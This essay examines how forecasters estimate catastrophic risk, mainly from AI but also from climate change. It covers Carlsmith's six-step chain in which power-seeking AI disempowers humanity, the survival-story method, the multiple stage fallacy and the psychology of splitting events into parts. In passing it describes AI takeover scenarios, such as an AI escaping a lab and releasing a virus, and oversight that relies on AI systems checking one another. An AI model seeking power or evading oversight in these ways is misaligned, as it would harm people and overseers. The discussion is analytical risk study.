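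AI companies try things out on weaker systems first. Yudkowsky accepts that they learn from this but doubts that they learn enough. People can safely experiment only on an AI that couldn't kill them, and an AI that could would be in a different position and might know it, just as someone you trust with a billion dollars is in a different position from someone you lend ten. People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience, as did the French generals who built the Maginot Line after the First World War and were defeated in 1940.

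Readers of the essay argued mainly about how much people would learn from the earlier tries. One pointed out that being "first" is a matter of degree. The first rocket to reach orbit meets conditions that no earlier rocket has met, but launching a capsule identical to ten that have flown safely to the International Space Station is hardly a first try. Another reader agreed that some tries would be critical but expected preparatory work on weaker AIs to reduce the overall risk substantially, and complained that the essay did nothing to settle how much. That complaint seems right. The Mars Observer shows that even a great deal of preparation may not be enough, but we can't use it to estimate how much we would learn about one AI model by testing the one before it.

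The essay also does not answer Pope's objection. Having only one try makes the builders' mistakes more dangerous, but a mistake by the critic is still, on average, good news.

### Default-failure and default-success

A forecast that a project will fail can contain many mistakes and still be right if nearly every way the project could turn out is bad. Lauro Langosco, who has worked on AI safety, calls an undertaking default-failure if it goes wrong unless much goes right, and default-success if it goes right unless several things go wrong. He uses software security as an example of default-failure. A carelessly written program is likely to have many holes, and an attacker needs only one. A reviewer who predicts a break-in through the login page may well be right that someone will break in, even if the attacker uses a different hole.

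An ordinary airline flight is default-success, because several safeguards have to fail together before the plane crashes. If a passenger expects a crash because one tyre looks worn, and the tyre turns out to be new, the passenger has almost no reason left to expect a crash, since the accident rate for airline flights is tiny. But if the specific reason for expecting the careless program to be hacked turns out to be wrong, a hack is still likely, because careless programs get hacked at a high rate.

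Yudkowsky made a similar comparison on Bankless. He thinks an operating system has effectively no chance of being secure if the team building it has heard about computer security but doubts that it is very hard. Pope's objection does not refute this version of the rocket argument. Finding the critic wrong still improves the odds, but by very little, because so many other things can go wrong.

The answer then depends on whether aligning an AI is like securing software. Pope thinks it isn't, because attackers adapt. A defence that stops 99% of new attacks soon stops almost none, since attackers switch to whatever still works. Neural network training doesn't search for ways around an alignment method as attackers do, so he regards a method that works 99% of the time as very close to a full solution. He suggests that builders could get closer still by training several models and having them check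 one another. That would work to the extent that the models fail independently, an assumption that was also the weak point in the layered arguments for the collider's safety. Pope accepts that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary, but he hopes builders can avoid ever creating one.

Pope and Yudkowsky also disagree about how different an AI's mind is likely to be from a human one. In the interview, Yudkowsky pictured all possible minds as a giant sphere, with every human being in one tiny corner. If an AI's mind could come from anywhere in the sphere, it would be very unlikely to care about what people care about. Pope replies that only a few ways of training a powerful AI are known to work, and that most of the training data comes from human writing. He concludes that the minds people are likely to build in the near future occupy a much smaller region, closer to our own.

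Pope's reply to the sphere argument is a good one, because you can infer little about someone's chance of hitting a target from its size unless you know how well they aim. A dartboard covers very little of a pub's wall, but most darts still hit it. However, training on human data may make an AI resemble people in only some respects. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky assumes that a superintelligence would understand people and says the problem is what it would want. Pope's evidence that AI can learn human ideas is stronger than his evidence that it will adopt human aims, though he argues that training shapes both. Neither of them can determine from the size of the target alone whether alignment fails by default.

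### Cowen's agnosticism

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks forecasters know too little to argue about any of this. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he points out that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do to the world. When people predict a high risk of extinction from AI, he recommends "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. He explains their pessimism by saying that destroying things is easier than creating them, and that a story in which everything blows up is easier to tell than one in which a complicated society holds together. He thinks people therefore become gloomier the longer they talk about the future from a blank slate.

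There is a good argument here against relying on vivid scenarios. Suppose someone explains how an AI escapes from a laboratory, hires a biologist and releases a virus. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less probable, because one more thing has to be true. And if stories of ruin are the easiest to tell, the number in circulation is a poor measure of the danger. Someone who became worried mainly by hearing such stories ought to worry less after reading Cowen.

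But extinction could happen in many different scenarios. Imagine 200 detailed and mutually exclusive futures, each with a probability of 0.5%, and people die out in 60 of them. Every future is very unlikely, as Cowen maintains, yet the chance of extinction is 30%. To conclude from his premise that extinction is unlikely, we would also need to know that only a few of the futures end that way. Yudkowsky's position is like that of the reviewer of the carelessly written program, who can be sure of a break-in without knowing which hole the attacker will use.

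Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. People wouldn't be reassured by their inability to predict what would happen.

He tries to reconstruct a better argument for Cowen and doesn't find one. One attempt counts the possible outcomes, but it wrongly treats them all as equally likely, however specific they are. The aliens might want to study us, convert us to their religion, buy uranium or colonise Venus, and if there are 100 such possibilities, "they kill everyone" gets a probability of only 1%. Thinking of another hundred would halve that estimate.

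A more promising argument appeals to a base rate. Of perhaps a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, none has wiped out humanity, so we would need strong evidence to think that AI will. Alexander replies that, by his count, a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times in human evolution, and the earlier one has always disappeared. His comparison is weaker, because the earlier species did not design their successors, and some lived alongside them for a long time. But it is enough to show that we can't choose between base rates without arguing about which past cases AI resembles, and that brings back the argument about AI that Cowen wanted to avoid.

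Alexander is less fair to Cowen's conclusion. Cowen's reason for going ahead with AI was not just that its effects are uncertain. He argued that the relatively calm period most living Americans have known is ending anyway, so we cannot stand still and may as well get some benefit from the change. He also supports alignment research and has funded some of it. However, he predicts that the good from technological upheaval will considerably outweigh the bad, which looks very much like the long-range forecast he says no one can make.

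If nobody can foresee what AI will do, that counts equally against Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom and near-certainty of survival. Cowen calls extinction a "distant possibility", and Alexander asks whether this means 33%, 5% or 1%. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, similarly complains that when fellow philosophers confidently dismiss the risk, it is often unclear whether they think it is negligible or think we should ignore it even though it isn't. Uncertainty alone would not support the first view, and the second is a claim about how to act.

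Alexander's rule has a problem too. He thinks that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it 50%. That works for nonsense words, but with real questions the answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Extinction gets 50% if the options are that AI kills everyone or that it doesn't, but 25% if we divide the future into extinction, human subjection to AI, peaceful coexistence and no powerful AI at all, and treat them as equally likely. Alexander avoids this problem in practice, because his estimate of 33% comes from thinking about AI and not from the rule.

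### How far should 99% fall?

Suppose someone's arguments, taken at face value, imply a 99% chance of catastrophe from AI. Doubting them lowers that figure if the fallback probability is below 99%, and the table shows by how much.

| Chance that the arguments are flawed | Result if the fallback is 95% | Result if the fallback is 50% | Result if the fallback is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.6% | 94.1% | 89.6% |
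| 30% | 97.8% | 84.3% | 70.8% |
| 50% | 97.0% | 74.5% | 52.0% |

A modest allowance for error leaves a very high estimate of disaster high, even if the fallback estimate is low. The chance of survival changes more proportionally. In the middle of the top row, it rises from 1% to 5.9%, making survival nearly six times as likely.

A pessimist might defend a fallback of 95% by saying that AI is default-failure, so disaster is likely whichever particular argument turns out to be wrong. But the claim that AI is default-failure may itself be wrong, in which case it can't support the fallback. The pessimist could account for this by separating the two kinds of mistake. For example, they might assign a 20% chance to being wrong only about the details, which would leave the danger at 95%, and a 10% chance to being wrong that safety is a narrow target, which would leave it at 20%. With the remaining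 70% at the original 99%, the total is about 90%.

Langosco changed his own estimate by about this much, from 99% to 90%. If his fallback had been 50%, this would imply about an 18% chance that his arguments were flawed. With a fallback of 10%, the chance would be about 10%. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made a similar allowance. The commenter was tempted to conclude that AI companies racing one another had "no chance in hell" of keeping control of their systems, but wanted to consider more counterarguments first, and so put the chance of failure at 80% or 90%. The commenter's estimate for catastrophe overall was lower still, because countries might agree on rules that made the race less dangerous.

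Optimists can't get much further than this by pointing out that pessimists may be wrong. To go from 99% to Pope's 5% by doubt alone, you would have to be about 95% sure that the arguments for disaster were flawed, even if you assumed that flawed arguments meant no danger. Nobody could be that sure merely because people often make mistakes. Pope instead went through Yudkowsky's arguments one at a time and tried to show what was wrong with each.

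## Do estimates built from a chain of steps come out too low?

Many forecasters split an argument for disaster into pieces and put a number on each. They list the things that must happen for the disaster to occur, estimate how likely each one is, and multiply. For three steps A, B and C, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

Each probability after the first is conditional, which means that it assumes the earlier steps have already happened.

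In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070. He calculated this from a chain of six steps leading to such a catastrophe, which he defined as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build powerful AI that makes plans and understands what power would do for it | 65% | 65% |
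| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Avoiding unintended power-seeking is much harder than building systems that seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

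Carlsmith didn't think any of the six steps was very unlikely, but multiplying his figures gives only about a 5% chance of all six. Raising each of the first five figures by ten percentage points would more than double the product, to 12%. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

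### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this method makes almost anything look unlikely, and calls it the multiple stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on a site Yudkowsky helped found, illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. By Silver's figures, he then had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

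Arbital allows that a low estimate may have been reasonable in 2015, since Trump's success surprised many people. The mistake was more likely in the figures for the last two stages, which should have been estimated as if Trump had already won the first four. Correcting only those two figures would have raised the forecast from about 1.6% to 4.7%. That is still low, so the example doesn't show that conditioning properly would have made Trump the favourite. It is also a single forecast that became famous because it failed.

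One of three ways people can go wrong when they multiply steps is by being reluctant to give high probabilities. Five steps at 80% each give 33%, while five at 90% give 59%, so a forecaster who says 80% when 90% is right underestimates the overall probability by almost half. With 24 steps, even 95% each gives only 29%, and reaching 90% overall would take about 99.6% for every step. Forecasters who have read about overconfidence may think it reckless to give a number that high.

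Another mistake is to forget that the outcome can happen without every step on the list. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates to avoid one. Carlsmith says the product of his own probabilities is a lower bound for the same reason. For example, scientists might build dangerous AI out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. That seems reasonable, because most stories in which AI takes over include most of his steps.

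The remaining mistake, failing to condition on the earlier steps, can have a much larger effect. Suppose a disaster needs five steps, and we don't know whether the world's institutions are weak or strong. Each step has a 95% chance if they are weak and a 35% chance if they are strong. The two cases are equally likely, so at the outset each step looks 65% likely, and multiplying five 65%s gives 12%. But the chance of all five steps is 77% if institutions are weak and 0.5% if they are strong, so the overall chance is the average of those, 39%.

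Multiplying still works here if we use the right conditional probabilities, which are 65%, 79%, 88%, 92% and 94%. They rise because each step that happens is further evidence that institutions are weak. But the forecaster has to give 94% to a last step that looked 65% likely at the start, and can only imagine the evidence that justifies the increase. Carlsmith had similar trouble imagining how frightened he would be once the dangerous machines existed.

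An earlier step can also make later steps less likely. If an AI system did a trillion dollars of damage, governments might act, which would make permanent loss of control less likely. An estimate that ignored this response would be too high. Carlsmith took it into account, which is partly why he gave his fifth step only 40%.

Several reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities for its steps. A later analysis compared each pair of steps across the reviewers and found that 13 of the 15 correlations were positive, meaning that reviewers who gave a high probability for one step tended to give high probabilities for the others. If the correlations were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, 13 or more would be positive only 0.4% of the time. But they aren't independent, because they all come from the same few reviewers, and the analyst put almost no weight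 on this calculation. One reviewer had also merged some of the steps, so the analyst had to divide his very high figures among them, which probably raised the correlations.

These correlations show that the reviewers differed in general outlook, but not that any of them failed to condition properly. They matter more to a reader who doesn't know which reviewer to trust. That reader is in the same position as someone who doesn't know whether institutions are weak or strong. Averaging the reviewers' figures for each step and then multiplying would give too low an answer, so it is better to average the reviewers' final estimates.

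Yudkowsky recommends giving up the method. Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends it. He had used it to estimate the chance that cryonics would work, so that people frozen after death could one day be revived. Arbital warns that sceptics will be tempted to list extra stages, but Kaufman says he wanted cryonics to work and had decided before building the model what probability would make him sign up. He thinks going through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long or difficult a project will be. He could still condition badly despite his good faith, but he is right that some outcomes need many things to happen. Carlsmith adds that using fewer steps, or guessing the answer directly, can hide how much has to happen.

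### Listing what must go right

The reviewer with the very high figures was Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. His numbers for Carlsmith's argument implied a risk of more than 77%, and he has put the chance of ruin from AI in our lifetimes above 90%. He thinks survival requires a long series of successes, because researchers have to solve the technical problems, the teams building AI have to work well, and the world has to coordinate. He thinks people misread him as predicting a long series of unlikely failures.

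Critics reply that this is the multiple stage fallacy in reverse. They say Soares can make survival look unlikely by listing hurdles, as Silver did with six hurdles to Trump's nomination. One critic gives the example of AI that can draw. Someone could once have argued that such a program would have to learn hands, then birds, then pleasing colours, and would surely fail at something, but one general method of learning dealt with all of them. Another reader objected that the early image generators were bad, and their makers could keep improving them because a bad picture does no harm.

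Soares anticipated this objection. He agrees that the hurdles are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competent humanity is, and that the chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate chances. However many problems he lists, his estimate of survival can't fall below the chance that humanity is more competent than he thinks. But he thinks that chance is small, and cites the American government's response to COVID-19, which included obstructing private testing.

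An invented example shows how much this concession matters. Suppose survival needs six things to go right. There is a 10% chance that humanity proves competent, in which case each has a 90% chance of going right. Otherwise each has a 30% chance. The average chance for each is 36%, and multiplying six of these together gives a 0.2% chance of survival. The correct figure is 5.4%, nearly all of it from the case in which humanity is competent. Adding a seventh requirement with the same odds would lower it only to about 4.8%. Soares's pessimism therefore depends much less on the length of his list than on his possibly mistaken judgment that institutions which handled a pandemic badly will also handle AI badly.

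### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, list the ways in which humanity might survive AI and work out the chance that all of them fail. They describe four:

- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful
- humanity bans the research
- powerful AI has goals that lead it to leave us alone
- people reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy us

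They consider a period of thousands of years, and they count near-extinction and the loss of meaningful control over our own lives as destruction.

Since any one of these would be enough, humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. At 10% each, it is 66%, and at 90% each, it is 0.01%. Someone who gives 10% to scientific barriers, 20% to a ban, 50% to alignment and 40% to oversight gets 21.6%. Moderate disagreements about each story therefore produce large disagreements about the chance of destruction. A pessimist who gives 10% throughout thinks destruction 6,561 times as likely as an optimist who gives 90% does, while the optimist thinks survival only about three times as likely as the pessimist does. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly give 6,561 as the ratio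 for survival.

They conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5% or so, because a lower figure requires great confidence in particular stories. For instance, if there is a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI gets built, alignment or oversight must have more than a 75% chance of saving us to keep the risk below 5%.

The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the list of survival stories may be incomplete. For example, many powerful AI systems might have goals that conflict with ours but keep one another in check, much as no single person has been able to take over the world. Overlooking a survival story makes the estimate of destruction too high, while overlooking a route to disaster makes an estimate like Carlsmith's too low. Dung therefore uses survival stories to set an upper bound on the risk and disaster stories to set a lower bound, and recommends using them together.

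In their response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in principle but doubt that they have missed much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. There may be other reasons, but they rarely matter. Such a list works for parties because we have been to many of them. Nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI, so we have much less reason to trust a list of the ways it could happen.

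The upper bound also holds only if the probabilities in it are right, and Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, gives a reason to doubt them. If people plan to oversee powerful AI mainly by using other AI, then they also lose much of their oversight if alignment fails. Grossi gives each story a 50% chance and supposes that half of the chance of successful oversight depends on aligned AI. If alignment fails, oversight then has only a 25% chance of working, which raises the risk from 6.25% to 9.4%. (He calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.) If a third of the chance of successful oversight depends on aligned AI and another third on a ban, the risk is 10.4%.

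A failed attempt at one kind of safety could also weaken another. In one of Grossi's scenarios, governments cut AI research after a frightening accident. Someone builds a powerful system anyway, largely by letting AI improve itself, and the methods for controlling it are out of date.

Grossi then adds a fifth category, for survival stories that nobody has thought of. Giving it a 50% chance halves the risk to 3.1%. If the category contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk drops to 0.39%. His figures range from 0.39% to 10.4%, a factor of 27, without any new information about AI. He concludes that we can't sensibly give a number or even a range for the risk, only a number that depends on what we assume about the unknown stories. That doesn't quite follow, because we needn't give 50% to every story we can't describe. But his figures do show that starting from 50% is a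 poor way to represent ignorance, which was also the problem with Scott Alexander's rule.

### How splitting an event changes people's estimates

Psychologists have found that describing an event in more detail changes how people judge it. The best-known result is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

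Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations would happen. The average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for both events, because the added step made the story more convincing.

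An estimate for a chain of steps can be too high when people judge the chain as a single story, and too low when they give each step a cautious probability and multiply. Arbital notes that someone who has learned to distrust detailed stories may be especially easy to persuade with a long chain of multiplied probabilities.

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) reports experiments on splitting an event into alternatives instead of steps. Participants judged that 58% of deaths in the United States were from natural causes. Others, asked about the parts separately, gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, which add up to 73%. Splitting an event this way, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternatives to the event lowers that probability. The effect was weaker when people estimated frequencies instead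 of probabilities.

One possible explanation was that participants took the researchers' choice of a category as a hint that it was common. To test this, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples had that many children. These participants knew the number was arbitrary, but their estimates still added up to more than 100%.

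Redelmeier and colleagues (1995) found the effect among doctors. They described one patient to 52 physicians and asked each about one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living one to ten years, and 69% for living longer. Only one of these can happen, but the estimates add up to 164%. The doctors overestimated whichever outcome they were asked about, whether it was good or bad.

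People also underestimate the likelihood of possibilities missing from a list. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. People who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed three branches that had received 39% between them, the figure for other problems should have risen to about 47%, but it rose to only 14%. This supports Dung's argument that adding a category for unknown survival stories won't correct an incomplete list. Adding a category for unknown disasters won't correct an incomplete list of disasters either.

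Fox and Clemen (2005) attribute such results to "partition dependence". They think people start by dividing the probability equally among the options listed, then adjust too little for what they know. If the options are "disaster" and "no disaster", the starting point for disaster is 50%. If the list has four kinds of disaster and one option for "no disaster", the starting point for disaster as a whole is 80%. Across five studies, they found that estimates were biased towards equal shares. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

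### Splitting both sides

The direction of the error depends on which outcome the forecaster splits and how.

| What the forecaster lists | Usual effect on the estimated risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Steps that must all happen for disaster | Too low |
| Separate ways for disaster to happen | Too high |
| Steps that must all happen for survival | Too high |
| Separate ways to survive | Too low |

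These tendencies can cancel out. A list of survival stories may make survival seem too likely because the forecaster underestimates how often the stories would fail together, or too unlikely because the list omits a good one. The evidence is much stronger for the effects of listing alternatives, which psychological experiments have tested, than for those of multiplying chains, where the case rests mainly on arithmetic and on well-known failures such as Silver's.

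A forecaster can protect against some of this by estimating disaster and survival with separate chains of steps and checking whether the two probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose one chain gives a 20% chance of disaster and the other gives a 40% chance of survival. The remaining 40% must belong to routes that neither chain includes, or to steps whose probabilities are too low. If the probabilities for the steps are sound, the risk is between 20% and 60%, and looking for the missing routes should narrow that range. If the chains had given 60% and 70%, the probability of at least one step would have to be too high.

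Carlsmith tried something similar in an appendix. He cut his six steps to three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He then restated the argument in terms of what would keep humanity safe and got about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. But he had deliberately made the numbers consistent across the versions, and he doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias. A better test would be to have someone who had not seen the first set of numbers estimate the second.

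## Does uncertainty about a model's inputs raise or lower the chance of disaster?

Carlsmith gave each step of his argument a single probability. Many forecasters instead run their model with a range of values for each input, as the asteroid trackers do. Widening the ranges can change the chance of disaster even when the best guess for every input stays the same.

A hypothetical climate model predicts 3°C of warming. Its results form a bell curve, or normal distribution, around 3°C, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1°C. About two thirds of the results lie between 2°C and 4°C. The table shows what happens if scientists become less sure and the standard deviation grows to 1.5°C.

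| Threshold | Chance of passing it, standard deviation 1°C | Chance of passing it, standard deviation 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 84% | 75% |
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4°C | 16% | 25% |
| 6°C | 0.1% | 2.3% |

The extra uncertainty makes disaster about 17 times as likely if it starts at 6°C, but less likely if it starts at 2°C, because more of the curve now lies below 2°C. Widening a bell curve without moving its centre brings the chance of passing any threshold closer to 50%, so the chance rises if the threshold is above the centre and falls if it is below.

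People who say that uncertainty about the climate is a reason to worry more are assuming that disaster starts above the warming we expect. For someone who thinks the expected warming is already disastrous, the same uncertainty is a reason to worry slightly less. This reasoning also assumes that the central estimate stays the same as uncertainty grows. If scientists discover a process that might add to warming but can't reduce it, the central estimate rises as the range of possible warming widens.

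### Harms that grow faster than their cause

Much of the damage from warming builds up gradually instead of starting at one temperature. Suppose it grows with the square of the warming, so that 2°C does 4 units of damage, 3°C does 9 and 4°C does 16. If we were certain of 3°C, we would expect 9 units. An even chance of 2°C or 4°C also averages 3°C, but the damage averages 10 units. With an even chance of 1°C or 5°C, the damage averages 13 units.

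This is an example of Jensen's inequality. For any function f that curves upwards,

average of f(X) ≥ f(average of X).

Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues applied this to climate change in 2014. They argued that if damage rises more and more steeply with temperature, greater uncertainty about warming means greater expected damage, so uncertainty is a reason for more concern about emissions.

Uncertainty about warming raises the expected damage if damage accelerates as temperatures rise, but damage can't accelerate forever, because there is only so much to lose. If a coral reef dies at 2°C, further warming can't damage it any more. An even chance of 1°C or 5°C is therefore better for the reef than a certain 3°C, because the reef would survive at 1°C.

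A model's output can also be a curved function of its inputs. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) uses a standard formula for how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Without feedbacks, the warming is about 1.2°C. Feedbacks, such as extra water vapour trapping more heat, change it to 1.2/(1 − g), where g measures their strength. If g is 0.6, the warming is 3°C. If g is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, the warming is either 2°C or 6°C, which averages 4°C. Symmetrical uncertainty about g therefore skews the uncertainty about warming upwards.

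A small addition to g raises warming most when g is already high. Weitzman adds 0.067 for greenhouse gases that warming would release, for example from thawing soils. This raises 7°C of warming to about 11.5°C, and 10°C to almost 23°C.

### Errors in the error rate

A forecaster's estimate of the spread can be wrong too. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, argues that forecasters should allow for errors in their error rates, and for errors in those allowances.

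In the warming example, suppose the standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.5°C or 1.5°C. The chance of passing 6°C is practically zero in the first case and 2.3% in the second, so overall it is 1.1%, about eight times the chance if the standard deviation is known to be 1°C. If the true value is equally likely to be 50% above or 50% below each of those two figures, the chance doubles to 2.3%, although the average standard deviation is still 1°C.

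Doubt about the standard deviation raises the chance of passing a threshold only when the threshold is distant. The same doubt lowers the chance of passing 4°C from 16% to 14%. Being unsure of the spread makes results very near the centre and very far from it more likely, and results in between less likely. Catastrophes usually lie far from the centre, so Taleb's argument applies to many of them, but it doesn't show that every bad outcome is more likely than a forecaster thinks.

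### The dismal theorem

Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, asked how uncertainty about the spread of possible outcomes affects the expected loss from climate change. He wanted to know how much people today should give up to leave a little more for future people who might be very poor.

Let C be consumption in about two centuries, as a multiple of today's, after subtracting the damage from climate change. An extra dollar matters more to poor people than to rich ones. Economists often take its value to be proportional to C^(−η), with η, the degree of risk aversion, at about 2. If consumption falls to a tenth of today's, an extra dollar is then worth 100 times as much. Weitzman assumes that the logarithm of C follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. If we know s, the average value of an extra future dollar is finite and proportional to

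exp(−ημ + ½η²s²).

But we have to estimate the standard deviation, s, from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the bell curves that might have produced them gives another curve, called Student's t. It looks much like a bell curve near the middle but has fat tails, meaning the probability of extreme outcomes falls off much more slowly. For a bell curve with a known standard deviation, the chance of a result more than six standard deviations above the centre is about one in a billion. If we estimate the standard deviation from ten observations instead, the chance is about 7 in 100,000.

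Expected harm can be infinite when harm grows faster than its probability shrinks. Suppose each step further into the tail makes the harm ten times as great. If each step is also 100 times less likely than the one before, the steps add 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on to the expected harm, and the total is finite. If each step is only five times less likely, they add 1, 2, 4 and so on, and the total grows without limit.

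The value of an extra dollar grows exponentially as the logarithm of consumption falls. If that logarithm follows a bell curve, the probability of very low consumption eventually shrinks fast enough to keep the average value of an extra future dollar finite. With Student's t, the probability shrinks too slowly, so the average is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it thin enough for a finite average. Weitzman calls his general version of this result the dismal theorem.

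Weitzman doesn't conclude that we should pay an infinite price to prevent climate change. To get a finite answer, he sets a minimum for consumption, based on how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of losing civilisation. Valuing civilisation at 100 times annual consumption per person, which is roughly the usual figure for a single human life, gives a minimum of 1% of today's consumption. Valuing it at 1,000 times gives a minimum of 0.1%. The expected loss depends heavily on this value, and we have little basis for choosing it. Weitzman points out that none of the existing climate models included consumption losses anywhere near 99%.

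The theorem is about expected loss, which can become enormous while the chance of disaster stays tiny. Weitzman also estimated that chance. He put the probability of warming by more than 10°C over the next two centuries or so at about 5%, and by more than 20°C at about 1%, assuming only a gradual response. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain scenarios don't meet. He went into more detail the following year.

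One condition is that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) imagines that we could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. If extinction were infinitely bad, we should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. No society behaves like that, and it seems reasonable to treat extinction as extremely but not infinitely bad.

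The tail must also be fat enough. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the probability density of very low consumption, c, is proportional to c^k, so a lower k means a fatter tail. Expected welfare is finite if

k + 2 − η > 0.

It is finite when k is 1.5 and η is 2.5, but infinite when k is 1 and η is 3.5. Both distributions have fat tails, so a fat tail alone isn't enough to make it infinite.

Nordhaus examined economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to see how fat the real tail might be. Output per person fell by at least 15% in about 11% of ten-year periods, and by more than half in about 1%. From the rate at which deeper slumps became rarer, he calculated that η would have to be at least 4 to produce an infinite result. His estimates for only the very worst slumps lower that figure to a little over 3. We can't learn much from these countries about a worldwide collapse,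 since they could still trade with richer neighbours and get help from them.

Nordhaus also criticises Weitzman's temperature figures. Weitzman averaged the upper limits from 22 studies of how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide. Nordhaus compares two studies of the same quantity, one with 10 observations and an upper limit of about 0.7, the other with 10,000 observations and an upper limit of about 0.02. The average of the limits is 0.36, but pooling the data gives a limit of 0.02, because the small study adds almost nothing to the large one. The criticism is fair, but climate studies share data and assumptions, so treating them as fully independent would make the combined range too narrow.

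He then uses 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide can't warm the planet by more than about 12°C, which would rule out an infinite loss. Weitzman had anticipated such a limit and argued that even if physics caps the temperature, we don't know how much damage very high temperatures would do, so the expected loss may still be huge and depend on arbitrary assumptions.

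*Testing the dismal theorem* estimated how fat the tails are in calculations of the social cost of carbon, the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Two of the three commonly used climate-economy models it examined did not support the theorem. The third did when it gave a lot of weight to harm in the distant future, and earlier published estimates gave qualified support. An infinite expected loss therefore looks unlikely for climate change, but the answer can still depend on barely known parts of the tail, as Weitzman argued.

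Even when uncertainty about a model's inputs raises the chance of disaster, it may not change the best policy. Nordhaus suggests testing this by recalculating a decision with rarer and rarer events included. Suppose a building code designed for the worst earthquake in 100 years keeps houses 100 metres from a fault. We can ignore rarer earthquakes if including the worst in 1,000 or 10,000 years hardly changes that distance, but not if the distance keeps growing, to 200 metres, 400 metres and a kilometre. And if nothing could stop the very largest asteroids, their probability shouldn't affect how much we spend on deflecting smaller ones.

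### Why the galaxy might be empty

Spread can seem to have the opposite effect when a model multiplies several uncertain numbers. The best-known example concerns the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of other civilisations even though the galaxy has so many stars that we would expect some. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that much of the puzzle comes from using a single best guess for each number.

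"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a simple example in which nine things must happen around a star to produce a civilisation. Each has a probability between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gives each star a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a civilisation. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none is less than 1 in 10^43.

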